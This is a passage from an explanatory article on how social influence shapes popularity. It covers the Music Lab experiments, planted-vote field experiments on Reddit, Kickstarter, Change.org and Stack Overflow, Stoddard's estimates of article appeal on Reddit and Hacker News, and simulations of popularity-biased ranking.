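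The new visitors were older, more often male and more international. They listened to about twice as many songs as the visitors to the original list experiment but downloaded only 17 percent of them, compared with 40 percent. Their tastes also differed, with a correlation of only 0.37 between the songs' measured appeal in the two groups. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the original eight influence worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

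Inequality in the influence worlds was still similar to that in the original list experiment. Success was again less predictable than in the independent world, but more predictable than it had been for the original visitors. Salganik and Watts suspect that predictability rose because people tried more songs, so fewer good ones went unnoticed. If so, a page's ranking would depend less on luck if readers looked further down the page.

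Hits in one group were almost no help in predicting hits in the other. Market shares from an influence world in the original list experiment predicted those in the new group's influence world slightly less accurately than a guess that all songs would do equally well. Predicting from the new group's own independent world reduced the error by 38 percent.

### When popularity corrects itself

In the reinforcing loop, people who follow the crowd extend the leader's advantage. But when the leader is a weak item, people who ignore the crowd reduce its lead, and the smaller lead then persuades fewer of those who come later. Van de Rijt argues that this correction usually outweighs the reinforcement. For a weaker item to keep its lead, the next person must choose it with a probability at least as high as its share of all choices so far.

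Suppose only 15 percent of people would choose option A over option B if they didn't know what others chose. By accident, 95 of the first 100 people choose A. The next 100 see this and end up halfway between their own preferences and the crowd's, so 55 of them choose A, and A's overall share falls to 75 percent. If the following 100 do the same, 45 of them choose A, and its share falls to 65 percent. If this pattern continues, the share eventually returns to 15 percent.

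How quickly A's share falls depends on how independently people choose. If everyone sees up-to-date counts and goes halfway towards the crowd, A loses its majority after about 420 more people. If they go 80 percent of the way, it takes about 6,100. In both cases A's share eventually returns to 15 percent, but only if enough people come.

Van de Rijt looked for such a correction in Music Lab by splitting the downloads in each influence world into an earlier and a later half and comparing each half with the songs' appeal. The table shows the average rank correlation over the eight worlds. The benchmark is the correlation for a sample of the same size from the independent world.

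| | Earlier half | Later half | Benchmark, later half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid experiment | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| List experiment | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. By the later half of the grid experiment, people's choices matched the songs' appeal about as well as choices made without seeing download counts. In the list experiment, they still matched it less well than this benchmark, and in one world the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46. The true gap may be smaller, because the benchmark samples come from the same downloads that define appeal, which probably makes the benchmark a little too high.

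Van de Rijt's claim is about the order of the songs. If a better song eventually overtakes a worse one in every world, the ranking becomes predictable, even if the winning margin differs between worlds. Van de Rijt does not dispute that social influence made success more unequal, or that a song's market share varied between worlds.

Simulations by Krumme and colleagues gave a similar result for quality but not for predictability. When they extended the list experiment from about 2,500 listens to 100,000, downloads per 100 listens rose from 39 to 51, because visitors increasingly tried songs they went on to like. Yet unpredictability, measured by market share, fell only from 1.2 to 0.83 percentage points, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69. Visitors could therefore get better at finding good songs while each song's success still varied between simulated worlds.

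### An experiment that ran for longer

None of the Music Lab worlds ran long enough to show where the correction would end, so van de Rijt designed an experiment with fewer options and more people. The 5,068 participants answered seven questions, each with two answers, such as which of two artworks they preferred. When participants saw no counts, between 31 and 41 percent chose the less popular answer. In the main test, the less popular answer started with a false lead of about 93 percent to 7.

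The first 100 people who saw the false counts chose the less appealing answer about half the time. Later participants saw a smaller lead for that answer and chose it less often. In the end, the more appealing answer won a majority on all seven questions.

The result changed when popularity also controlled which answers people could see. In another version, with 550 participants, the software picked two earlier choices at random and offered each participant only those answers. If the two choices matched, the software recorded that answer automatically. In this version, the weaker answer kept its lead on two of the seven questions.

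When 93 percent of earlier choices are for A, both sampled choices are A about 86.5 percent of the time. Only 13 percent of participants see both answers and can choose between them. If 55 percent of them choose A, they add about 7.2 percentage points, and A gets 93.7 percent of the new choices, so its lead grows. If 40 percent choose A, it gets only 91.7 percent, and its lead shrinks. The weaker answer kept its lead on two questions, the only two where participants chose it more than half the time.

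A page sorted by votes falls between these two versions. Readers can scroll down to an unpopular post, but most don't. Van de Rijt takes the list experiment as evidence that sorting alone usually can't prevent correction, because neighboring songs get nearly the same attention, so a better song can move up one place at a time.

### When a small lead is enough

Correction can also fail when people respond to which option is ahead rather than by how much. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, including van de Rijt, 2026) gives a simple condition for choices between two options. The gap in appeal is the difference in how often people choose each option when the two are tied. If moving from just behind to just ahead raises the weaker option's chance of being chosen by more than this gap, the weaker option can stay ahead permanently.

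Suppose people choose A 45 percent of the time when the two are tied, so the gap in appeal is 10 percentage points. If they choose it 35 percent of the time when it is just behind and 55 percent when it is just ahead, the jump is 20 points. Once A has 51 percent of the choices, the next person has a 55 percent chance of choosing it, and its lead grows. For these values, Gelastopoulos and colleagues' formula gives A at least a 13 percent chance of staying ahead for good.

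They checked this condition against three parallel-worlds experiments with 57 questions in total, including van de Rijt's seven. The weaker option finished ahead in at least one world on 28 of the 29 questions where the jump exceeded the gap, but on only 5 of the 26 where it didn't. The other two questions had too little data. The test is somewhat generous, because most of it used the same data to estimate the jump and to see which option won. Some worlds had only 100 participants, and a few of their leads might have reversed later.

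The effect was strongest when participants learned only which side was ahead, and it tended to be weaker for questions of taste. This helps explain why the better answer won every time in van de Rijt's main test, where people saw exact counts and most questions were about taste.

Sorting a list by votes also creates jumps, because an item that leads by one vote gets the same position as one that leads by a thousand. Analytis and colleagues proved earlier that a poor order can become permanent when people respond only to rank. Gelastopoulos and colleagues note that no general theory yet covers lists of many items where people respond to both rank and counts, as in Music Lab.

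The size of the jump probably depends on the place in the list. Almost half the visitors to the list experiment tried the top song, while only about 5 percent tried one in the middle, so attention must have fallen much more steeply near the top. If 50 percent of visitors try the first song and 40 percent try the second, the second gains on the first only if its listeners download it over 25 percent more often. Further down, where neighboring songs get nearly equal attention, a much smaller advantage would be enough, so a song that doesn't deserve its place could be hardest to displace when it is first.

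Sorting by popularity is also only one way to use information about earlier choices. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues report an experiment in which social influence did not inherently lead to unpredictability.

Songs in Music Lab had more time to find an audience than posts on a news site do. The songs did not age, no new ones arrived and the experiments ran for weeks, whereas a post on Reddit or Hacker News has only hours to attract votes. A good post that has an unlucky start may be too old to climb by the time enough people have seen it, while a lucky start may bring a weak post most of its votes before later readers can correct the ranking.

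## Planted votes: what one early push does on a working site

Salganik and Watts gave every song a false count when they inverted the Music Lab chart. Other researchers have run gentler tests on working sites, giving randomly chosen items one extra vote, donation or award and leaving the rest alone. Random selection should make the two groups about equally appealing, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the push.

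### One vote on a comment

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The experiment ran for five months on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see an upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than the next person to see a comment given no vote. The upvoted comments' final ratings averaged 25 percent higher, and these comments were 30 percent more likely to end with a very high rating.

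Position bias probably played no part in this. Glenski and Weninger (2016) note in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site listed comments by recency rather than popularity, so an extra vote could not move a comment up the page.

The displayed vote might have attracted people who upvote most things anyway, or it might have changed what people thought of the comment. The researchers could check which because they followed the same users over time. Taylor's 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias reports that the planted votes increased voting, with little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

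Planted downvotes made no lasting difference on average, because some readers followed the downvote and others voted against it, and the two reactions cancelled out. Suppose a comment would normally get five upvotes and one downvote, for a net score of 4. If a planted downvote brings two extra upvotes and two extra downvotes, the score is still 4.

It is less clear why readers corrected downvotes but not upvotes. Aral told MIT News that people are more skeptical of negative social influence than of positive. Duncan Watts, who helped create Music Lab, suggested that friends step in to defend a comment, and asked whether this site's users were unusually positive. If they were, any comment that got more attention would collect mostly upvotes, whether the planted vote was up or down.

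The effect also depended on the subject. Upvotes led to more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

### One vote on Reddit

On Reddit, a vote can change a post's position as well as its displayed score. From September 2013 to January 2014, a program written by Glenski and Weninger picked the newest post on the site every two minutes and upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. It did this with 93,019 posts, about 31,000 for each treatment, and recorded their scores four days later. The researchers then removed their own vote from each score.

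The upvoted posts finished 11.02 percent higher on average than the untreated ones, and the downvoted posts finished 5.15 percent lower. Collins reports in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* that the upvoted posts averaged just over 32 points, so the untreated posts must have averaged about 29, and the planted upvote raised the average by roughly three points.

Few posts were anywhere near these averages, since at least half finished with 2 points or fewer. The gains were concentrated in a small number of posts, more like one post in 1,000 gaining 3,000 points than all 1,000 gaining three each. The upvote made the most difference among high-scoring posts, raising the chance of reaching 1,000 points by 7.9 percent and the chance of reaching 2,000 by 24.6 percent. Both figures are quite uncertain because so few posts get that far.

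The big hits also make the averages noisy, so the differences in means became clear only when Glenski and Weninger excluded the top 1 percent of posts. Tests that compare whole distributions, which depend less on a few huge scores, showed a modest effect in both directions. At any score threshold, the shares of upvoted and untreated posts that reached it differed by at most 8 percentage points.

Downvotes mostly lowered the scores of posts that would have had low or middling scores anyway, and did not reduce a post's chance of a very high score. The affected posts had few points to lose, which helps explain why the average score fell by only 5 percent.

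Glenski and Weninger expected an immediate vote to matter more than a late one. To test this, their program waited for a random time of up to an hour before voting. For posts, the delay made no significant difference. This is plausible because a typical post still has hardly any votes after an hour, and Reddit's hot formula gives a second net vote the same large weight whenever it comes. The experiment also had only about 4,400 posts for each combination of vote and delay, and with scores this uneven, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

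The results for 96,486 comments were nearly the reverse. A planted upvote did not reliably raise the average score, though tests on the whole distribution detected a small effect. A planted downvote lowered the average by 37.4 percent. Timing also mattered more for comments, and an upvote planted an hour late had no detectable effect.

Glenski and Weninger think visibility explains the damage from downvotes. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single downvote could hide a new comment. The researchers didn't record where the comments stood, so this is a guess, but it would explain why Reddit's users failed to undo the downvotes while users of the other site did. Later readers can correct the score of a downvoted comment if it keeps its place in a chronological list, but not if it is hidden from them.

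### First gifts on four platforms

Arnout van de Rijt, whose later reanalysis of Music Lab found that popularity corrected itself, published broader experiments in 2014 with Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil. They gave an early success to randomly chosen projects, reviews, people and petitions on four platforms. The table combines results quoted in Healy's *Success Breeds Success up to a Point* (2014) with petition figures from *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016). Its figures for later success exclude the early success that the researchers gave.

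| Platform | Sample | Gift | Average later success without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (funding for projects) | 200 new projects with no donors | a small donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new, unrated reviews | a "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 of the most productive 1% of editors | an award | fewer awards | more awards |
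| Change.org (petitions) | 200 recent petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

On Kickstarter, 70 percent of the projects with a planted donation attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39 percent of the rest. The gaps lasted until each study ended, after two weeks for the reviews and a month for the awards. The difference for petitions was small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.079).

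A second Kickstarter experiment tested whether a larger initial gift leads to more success. Some projects got nothing, some got 1 percent of their goal from one donor, and some got 4 percent from four separate donors. Of these groups, 32, 74 and 87 percent of projects, respectively, attracted other donors. The first planted donor added 42 percentage points, while the next three added only 13, an increase that was not statistically significant. In the university's release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), Kang said that the initial boost is what matters and that help does much more for those who start with very little.

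The measure exaggerates this, though. A share can't go above 100 percent, so four donors could not have had four times the effect of one. The number or size of later donations would be a fairer test of whether the effect grows in proportion to the number of early donors.

In the follow-up on Change.org, van de Rijt and colleagues tried to measure social influence alone. They posted 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Even 59 was too few to get a petition onto the site's list of popular petitions, so the planted signatures could influence only people who had already found the page. Counting only people who signed just one of the petitions, the average number of later signatures was 0.47 with 5 planted signatures, 0.51 with 23, 0.62 with 41 and 0.81 with 59. It took about 150 planted signatures to produce one additional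 signature.

These were unpopular petitions, and most of their signatures came from people who signed many of them, including one person who signed 321. When the researchers included these repeat signers, the trend was no longer statistically significant. Every petition also started with at least five signatures, so the experiment didn't test the step from none to one, where the Kickstarter gifts had the largest effect.

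### An upvote on Stack Overflow

The most recent of these experiments tracked the people who received the votes as well as their posts. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) planted upvotes from June to October 2022 on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. ChatGPT was released shortly afterward and sped up a decline in the site's activity. The final sample has 22,856 questions, each from a different user. Of these, 3,287 got one planted upvote within six hours of posting, 3,432 got that upvote and another two hours later, and 16,137 got none.

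Stack Overflow uses votes to rank questions, and the planted votes made questions more visible. After four weeks, upvoted questions averaged 88 views and 1.08 answers, compared with 75 views and 0.95 answers for untreated ones. Among questions that nobody had answered at the start, an upvote raised the chance of getting an answer by 7.9 percentage points.

But other users did not add more upvotes. Leaving out the planted votes, the score of an untreated question rose by an average of 0.07 over the four weeks, and that of an upvoted question rose by 0.06. The untreated questions gained roughly one net vote for every 900 views, so a dozen extra views should bring only about 0.01 votes, too few for even this large an experiment to detect. A vote raised visibility, but visibility brought almost no votes, so the reinforcing loop hardly turned. (Another table in the appendix gives upvoted questions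 0.22 more votes, which is hard to reconcile with this result.)

The two groups already differed when the researchers first recorded the questions, with answers on 20.7 percent of the untreated ones and about 14 percent of the upvoted ones. Wachs and colleagues attribute this to users deleting unanswered questions, which happened more often in the untreated group. However, the groups' overall losses differed by only one to four percentage points, which seems too little to explain the gap. The untreated questions also had more views and comments, so they may have been slightly older. In that case the upvoted questions had more answers still to come, and the 7.9-point figure would be somewhat too high.

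The planted votes also made the people who asked the questions more active. Within four weeks, 28.8 percent of those with an upvoted question asked another, compared with 27.1 percent of the others, a relative increase of 6.3 percent. Those with an upvoted question were also more likely to answer somebody else's (18.4 percent compared with 16.3 percent, a relative increase of 12.9 percent). A second upvote had no detectable further effect on either, but the experiment was too small to find a modest one. These results are less robust than the paper's main text suggests. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing questions, a single upvote still has a positive effect on both asking and answering, but the combined effect of one and two upvotes could be slightly negative for each.

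### Encouragement or ranking?

An upvote may encourage a post's author directly, or it may lift the post in the ranking and so bring an answer that keeps the author on the site. To estimate how much the ranking contributes, Wachs and colleagues asked what would have to be true if it accounted for the upvote's entire effect.

Among authors whose questions were still unanswered at the start, a planted upvote raised the share who got an answer by 7.9 percentage points and the share who asked again by 2.7 points. For answers to account for the whole increase in asking, getting one would have to make an author 34 points more likely to ask again (2.7 / 7.9). Among authors without a planted vote, those who got an answer were only 6.8 points more likely to ask again, after adjusting for their past activity and the question's early views. Answers can therefore explain at most about a fifth of the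 upvote's effect on asking.

The same calculation for answering other people's questions requires an effect of 29 points, and the observed difference is 18.7, so up to 65 percent of that effect could come from the ranking (margin of error 31 to 98 percent). Both limits assume that the observed differences overstate the effect of an answer, which is plausible because keen users probably write questions that are easier to answer.

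The remaining effect mixes encouragement with other influences that the experiment can't separate. An upvote on a question also earned its author 10 reputation points, when the median author had 15, and the notification may have brought people back to the site.

One result doesn't easily fit the encouragement account. When a question already had an answer, the planted upvote had no detectable effect on the question's author, who should still have welcomed the appreciation. Wachs and colleagues stress that this group was large enough to rule out effects of more than 5 points. But the effects elsewhere were only 2 to 3 points, and the margin of error in this group was about 3 points either way, so an effect of the usual size could have gone undetected.

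After twelve weeks, the effect on asking had almost disappeared, while the effect on answering was still 6.4 percent. Both figures are running totals, so the extra answerers may all have appeared early. In the second month alone, upvoted authors were no more likely than others to answer someone, though this analysis covered only questions with no answer at the start.

### Why the pushes differ so much in strength

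Percentages make these experiments hard to compare. In the 2016 petition study, going from 5 to 59 planted signatures raised later signatures by 72 percent, compared with the 11 percent gain on Reddit, but that 72 percent was only a third of a signature on average. The next table shows the average gain divided by the size of the push.

| Push | Average later gain | Gain per planted vote or gift |
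|---|---|---|
| Epinions, one rating | 3.5 ratings | 3.5 |
| Reddit posts, one upvote | about 3 points | about 3 |
| Kickstarter, one donation | 1.4 donations | 1.4 |
| Change.org in 2014, 12 signatures | 0.6 signatures | 0.05 |
| Change.org in 2016, 54 more signatures | 0.3 signatures | 0.006 |
| Stack Overflow, one or two upvotes | no votes detected | about 0 |

The effect of an early push depends a lot on how much support the item already had. The Epinions reviews and Kickstarter projects had none before the push, while the 2016 petitions already had a few signatures. The researchers had also picked Epinions reviews that they considered very helpful, so readers had good reason to agree with the planted rating.

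A planted vote on Reddit could also bring a post new readers by raising its position, while the petition signatures could only sway people who were already reading. Even so, displayed votes alone raised ratings by 25 percent on the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, so an early push can work without changing the ranking. On Stack Overflow, better visibility brought answers rather than votes, because few readers of a question there vote on it.

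### From an 11 percent gain to a runaway lead

The 25 percent increase that Muchnik and colleagues found is a total, measured after voting had finished. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the increase repeated with each round of voting, which would have multiplied a comment's rating by more than nine after ten rounds.

A feedback loop keeps going only if each vote leads, on average, to at least one more. Suppose each vote on a Reddit post leads to 0.75 further votes. One planted vote then brings 0.75 votes, those bring 0.56, those bring 0.42, and so on. The chain stops after adding about three extra votes, which is close to what Glenski and Weninger measured. If each vote led to 1.1 more, the chain would keep growing until the post aged or ran out of readers. The average also hides differences between posts. The few that became hits may well have gained more than one further vote per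 vote for an hour or two, while most stayed near zero.

The 11 percent gain on Reddit is also far smaller than strictly proportional growth would produce. A new post starts with its submitter's own vote, so a planted upvote doubles its score. In Wu and Huberman's model of Digg, where votes grow by a percentage that doesn't depend on the total, doubling the starting votes would double the final count. A Reddit post's score must therefore depend mostly on other things, such as its appeal, its timing, the posts around it or later luck.

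The average effect of an early push can be small even when a push determines whether a particular post succeeds, because sites have thresholds. On Hacker News, a vote that gets a story into the main ranking just when the first page has room could lead to dozens more votes, though the same vote would lead to none for most stories.

People who want to promote a post have noticed this effect. Glenski and Weninger describe "vote nudging", in which a user asks a few friends for early upvotes and then leaves the post to grow normally. They suggest that three or four votes would also protect the post from a stray downvote. But they tested only single votes, and the Kickstarter and Stack Overflow results suggest that the second, third and fourth votes would each add less than the first.

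## Reddit, Hacker News and simulated markets: does popularity follow appeal?

Planting a vote can measure how much an early push matters, but not whether the top posts are the ones readers like best. In Music Lab, appeal and success were only loosely related. This relationship is harder to measure on Reddit or Hacker News, because neither site has a separate group of users who vote without seeing the ranking. Stoddard used ordinary voting records from 2014 to estimate what would happen if users couldn't see it.

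### Separating appeal from position

Stoddard recorded the positions and votes of articles on Hacker News and in five large Reddit communities every ten minutes for about two weeks. Each article moved through many positions, and many different articles appeared at each position, so the data make it possible to separate the effect of an article's position on its votes from the effect of its appeal.

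Suppose article A gets 12 votes in ten minutes in 10th place, and 6 in ten minutes after dropping to 20th. Article B gets 9 votes in ten minutes in 20th place. If nothing else changed, an article gets twice as many votes in 10th place as in 20th, and B has one and a half times the appeal of A. B would have received about 18 votes in 10th place.

Other things do change, so Stoddard's full model has four factors:

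expected votes in ten minutes = appeal × position × age × displayed score

Appeal is a fixed number for each article, and each place in the ranking has its own position factor. The age factor changes by a constant percentage per hour to account for novelty decay, and the last factor, a power of the article's current score, accounts for social influence. Votes vary around the expected number according to a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of independent events. A regression finds the values that make the recorded votes most likely. For Reddit, Stoddard also multiplied each article's appeal by the difference between its shares of upvotes and downvotes.

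Stoddard tested the method on Music Lab, where the true answer is known. The model used data from only the eight worlds with visible download counts and a sorted list to predict each song's downloads in the independent world. According to the shorter conference version of Stoddard's paper, the predictions explained 80 percent of the variation between songs and were consistently about 10 percent too low.

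This task was easier than the one on the live sites because each song had eight separate histories, while an article on Reddit has only one. Good luck in one world could cancel out bad luck in another. The songs also didn't age, so Music Lab couldn't test the age factor.

On the live sites, the model explained 52 to 65 percent of the variation in votes in held-out ten-minute intervals. These intervals came from articles also used to fit the model, so the test doesn't show that it could predict the success of a new article. Accounting for an article's age raised the figure for Hacker News from 51 to 63 percent, but on Reddit it made little difference or slightly worsened the predictions. Stoddard dropped the score factor for r/news and r/pics because the full model implied that positions 200 to 300 there got more views than the top 50.

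### How closely votes followed appeal

Stoddard then compared each article's estimated appeal with its final score and its estimated number of views. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two orders match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Appeal and final score | Appeal and views |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
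| r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Music Lab | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Articles with similar appeal could end up with very different scores, but mediocre articles rarely became top hits and very appealing ones rarely finished with low scores. Stoddard concluded that popularity on these sites reflected quality better than expected. The abstract of the final version, *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, describes popularity a little more cautiously as a "relatively strong reflection" of quality.

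The correlation with views is the better test of the reinforcing loop. If every article had the same number of views, the more appealing ones would still get more votes, so the first column would be high even if the ranking hadn't helped readers find them. The second column shows whether more appealing articles got better places, which happened much less reliably on Hacker News than on Reddit. The lower figure fits Stoddard's expectation that weak articles would linger on the Hacker News front page because users can't vote stories down. Yet Hacker News also has the highest correlation between appeal and score.

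The Reddit figures don't fit together well. If a score were appeal times views, it would correlate with appeal at least as strongly as views do, but in all five communities the score correlates less. The model probably misses a large part of the voting. Stoddard used only observations from weekday daytime hours and left out the top five places in each community (the top 15 in r/pics), because posts there often also appear on Reddit's main front page, where a different audience votes on them. Final scores include the votes from the excluded hours and places.

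Stoddard's method may also make popularity look more deserved than it was, because it estimates appeal from the same votes that make up the score. Suppose a well-known programmer sends followers to a Hacker News story and 50 of them upvote it. Position, age and displayed score can't explain these votes, so the model attributes them to the story's appeal. The story's score and its estimated appeal both rise, although ordinary readers like it no better than before. An independent estimate of appeal, such as the one from Music Lab's separate world, would not have this problem.

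### Good links that failed the first time

A study by Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech seems to contradict Stoddard's result. Gilbert found that 52 percent of the links that reached Reddit's front page had been posted at least once before by a different user without becoming popular, according to Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013). He began the study after students complained that links they had posted failed, then succeeded when somebody else posted them. Olson (2015) points out in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* that the data came only from the picture community r/pics.

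The 52 percent is a share of the links that eventually succeeded. It leaves out good links that never did, so it doesn't directly measure how often good links fail. If every link good enough for the front page eventually reached it, 48 percent of good links would have succeeded on their first try. If only half of them ever did, the first-try success rate would be 24 percent. The 48 percent is therefore the highest the rate could be.

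A link that failed at first may succeed when reposted through luck, or because the second user chose a better title, time of day or community. Gilbert found that most reposts had a new title, but most of the new titles shared more than half their words with the original. If titles explain the difference, Gilbert wrote, "the mechanism is probably subtle." Erik Martin, Reddit's general manager at the time, said that links posted by bots seldom become popular until a person reposts them, and that some political communities filter out biased titles.

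Martin also argued that little is lost if a link catches on only at the third attempt, since the site exists for its readers rather than for the people who submit links, and that "truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem." Reposting does fix many of the failures for readers. If a good link has a one in three chance each time, three independent attempts give it a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and five give it 87 percent. Reposting helps less with breaking news, which may be stale by the third attempt, or with original work that only its creator would think to post.

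Stoddard found evidence of this repair in 61,110 videos uploaded to YouTube and submitted to r/videos in 2012. Videos with more than a million YouTube views were submitted an average of 3.6 times, compared with 1.5 for all videos. Among the videos that eventually did well on Reddit, 59 percent of those with over a million views succeeded on the first submission, compared with 76 percent of the rest. The gap probably arose because the better-known videos had more chances to succeed later, not because they did worse on the first submission. YouTube views are a weak measure of appeal, though, because YouTube has its own popularity loop.

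Olson counted every post across the whole site from August 2014 and found that about 52 percent ended with a score of 1 or less, meaning no net upvotes. The figure matches Gilbert's 52 percent only by coincidence, because Gilbert measured how often later hits had failed before, and Olson's count covers posts of any kind, including those that deserved to fail. It also includes posts with more downvotes than upvotes, which at least some users must have seen.

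About two thirds of these posts were in the "default" communities, which Reddit showed to everyone who had not chosen others. The rest were in smaller communities, where fewer posts compete but fewer people vote. A Reddit user who repeated the count for earlier years found that more than 75 percent of posts failed in this sense between 2008 and 2010, and that the share then fell to about half and stayed there. Olson guesses that the share is steady because Reddit may have a fixed carrying capacity, since new users bring new posts as well as new votes.

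### How both findings can be true

Stoddard reconciles the two results by describing popularity as a two-stage process. In the first stage, a handful of early voters decide whether a post gets much attention, and many posts disappear regardless of their merits. In the second, many more people vote on the remaining posts, and the more appealing ones usually become more popular.

Suppose a site receives 1,000 new posts, half of them good and half weak. A few early voters let through 30 percent of the good posts and 20 percent of the weak ones, leaving 150 good and 100 weak. Later voters then rank all the remaining good posts above all the weak ones. A researcher who studies only these 250 posts would find that popularity follows appeal perfectly, but would miss the 350 good posts that the early voters filtered out.

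Stoddard's sample includes only articles that attracted some attention. Of the roughly 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News, only 750 produced enough data for the analysis, so the correlation of 0.80 describes about 15 percent of submissions. Every article in the data had at least three votes, and the median was 21 votes on Hacker News and 38 on Reddit. In r/pics, only a quarter of the pictures reached the top 100.

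We don't know how appealing the missing posts were, because the model needs repeated observations to estimate appeal and a post that nobody sees produces none. Gilbert's reposts show that at least some of them could have been hits, and Stoddard thinks many good articles were probably overlooked. The sites' formulas make it hard for an overlooked post to recover, since it keeps ageing while it waits for its first votes.

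### Is appeal the right standard?

Stoddard and the Music Lab researchers both treat votes cast without social influence as the measure of merit. In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) object that this assumes social influence can't improve a crowd's choices. If people learn from each other's votes, a crowd that sees earlier votes might find better items than one that doesn't, but any difference from the independent votes would be treated as a mistake.

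The researchers therefore chose teaching, where merit can be measured without votes. They hired people on Mechanical Turk for two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art. Ten people in each course answered questions and explained their answers. Others upvoted the explanations they found good. Some voters saw earlier votes and a list sorted by them, while others saw a list in random order with no votes. New participants then read the two explanations with the most votes and took a test.

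Participants reported learning significantly more from the explanations that won under visible voting than from those chosen by independent votes, at random or by the researchers. Their test scores were also higher on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Professors who graded all the explanations saw no difference between the winners of visible and independent voting, and preferred the researchers' choices.

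The result is a reason not to assume that less independence always means worse choices, but it is weak evidence that visible votes improve them. The clear difference was in what people said they had learned, and each vote involved only 25 people. Celis and colleagues ran visible voting three times in each course but independent voting only once, so the independent voters may just have been unlucky. Visible voting also changed both the counts and the order of the list, so it is impossible to tell which change helped.

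Gizmodo reports that Reddit users usually vote without opening the article. Even a perfect estimate of a link's appeal would therefore mostly measure how much people like its headline.

### When following the crowd should help

Voting records can't show what would have happened if readers had relied more or less on the ranking. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) studies this with a simulated market. The simulation uses no data from real readers, so its results follow from the model's assumptions.

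The market has 1,000 items, each with a random quality between 0 and 1. Quality here means nearly the same as appeal, since it determines how often people choose an item when they don't know its popularity. Simulated readers arrive one at a time. With probability β, called the popularity bias, a reader chooses an item by rank. Otherwise the reader chooses each item with probability proportional to its quality. Each choice adds one to the item's popularity and updates the ranking.

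A second number, α, determines how strongly readers who choose by rank favor the top items. The item at rank r gets a share of their choices proportional to 1/r^α. Ciampaglia and colleagues call α the exploration cost, because a high value means readers rarely look beyond the first few items.

| α | Rank-based choices that go to first place | To the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 | 13% | 39% |
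| 2 | 61% | 94% |
| 3 | 83% | 99.6% |

The researchers measured success by the average quality of the items chosen. If β is 0, readers use only their own judgment. An item of quality 0.8 is then chosen twice as often as one of quality 0.4, which raises the average from 1/2 to 2/3. (The average is the integral of q² from 0 to 1, which is 1/3, divided by the integral of q, which is 1/2.) If β is 1, readers use only the ranking, so any item can end up on top regardless of its quality, and the average is 1/2.

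Ciampaglia and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 100 million choices for each combination of α and β between these extremes. When α was well below 1 or as high as 3, any popularity bias lowered the average quality. Some bias helped only when α was close to 1, and the best value of β was then about 0.3.

When α is 0, readers who choose by rank effectively choose at random, so they learn nothing from the crowd. A β of 0.3 then lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.62. When α is 3, a single item gets 83 percent of the choices made by rank, or 25 percent of all choices if β is 0.3. Even an item of perfect quality gets an average of only 0.14 percent of all choices from readers who judge for themselves, so it can't catch up with an early leader, and the ranking settles before it contains much information.

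When α is 1, readers who choose by rank favor the top items enough to benefit from a good order, but they still spread their choices over many items, so one undeserved leader does less damage. Even a perfect ranking would bring only a modest gain. Readers who followed it would choose items with an average quality of 0.87, and a β of 0.3 would raise the overall average from 0.67 to 0.73. The gain in the simulations must be smaller, because the ranking is never perfect.

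Ciampaglia and colleagues also measured how well the popularity ranking matched the quality ranking. The match was always best without popularity bias, though it stayed fairly good with a moderate bias. So even when popularity bias leaves the average reader better off, some weak items are chosen too often and some good ones too rarely.

The researchers suggest that a site could estimate its own α from how engagement falls with position and then adjust its ranking. Social Protocols' estimates of upvote shares on Hacker News correspond to an α of about 0.9 between first and 40th place. But the shares fall more slowly than this near the top and faster further down, and position is not the only cause. The model also leaves out new items, ageing and differences in taste. Its readers who ignore the ranking can judge all 1,000 items without effort, which nobody on a real site can do. An α near 1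 is therefore no reason to expect popularity ranking to help on Hacker News.

### Which orders can last

Simulations show what usually happens in one model, but Analytis and colleagues proved that rankings eventually stop changing in a family of models, including those with lists of any length. Their theorem mainly requires that when the better of two items is ahead, it gains votes faster on average than the other.

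The proof relies on the fact that each time the better item takes the lead, it has at least some fixed chance of never losing it. If that chance is 10 percent, the probability that the item takes the lead and loses it 50 times is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. The chance that the two items keep swapping places forever is therefore zero. The same argument applies to every pair, so the whole ranking eventually stops changing.

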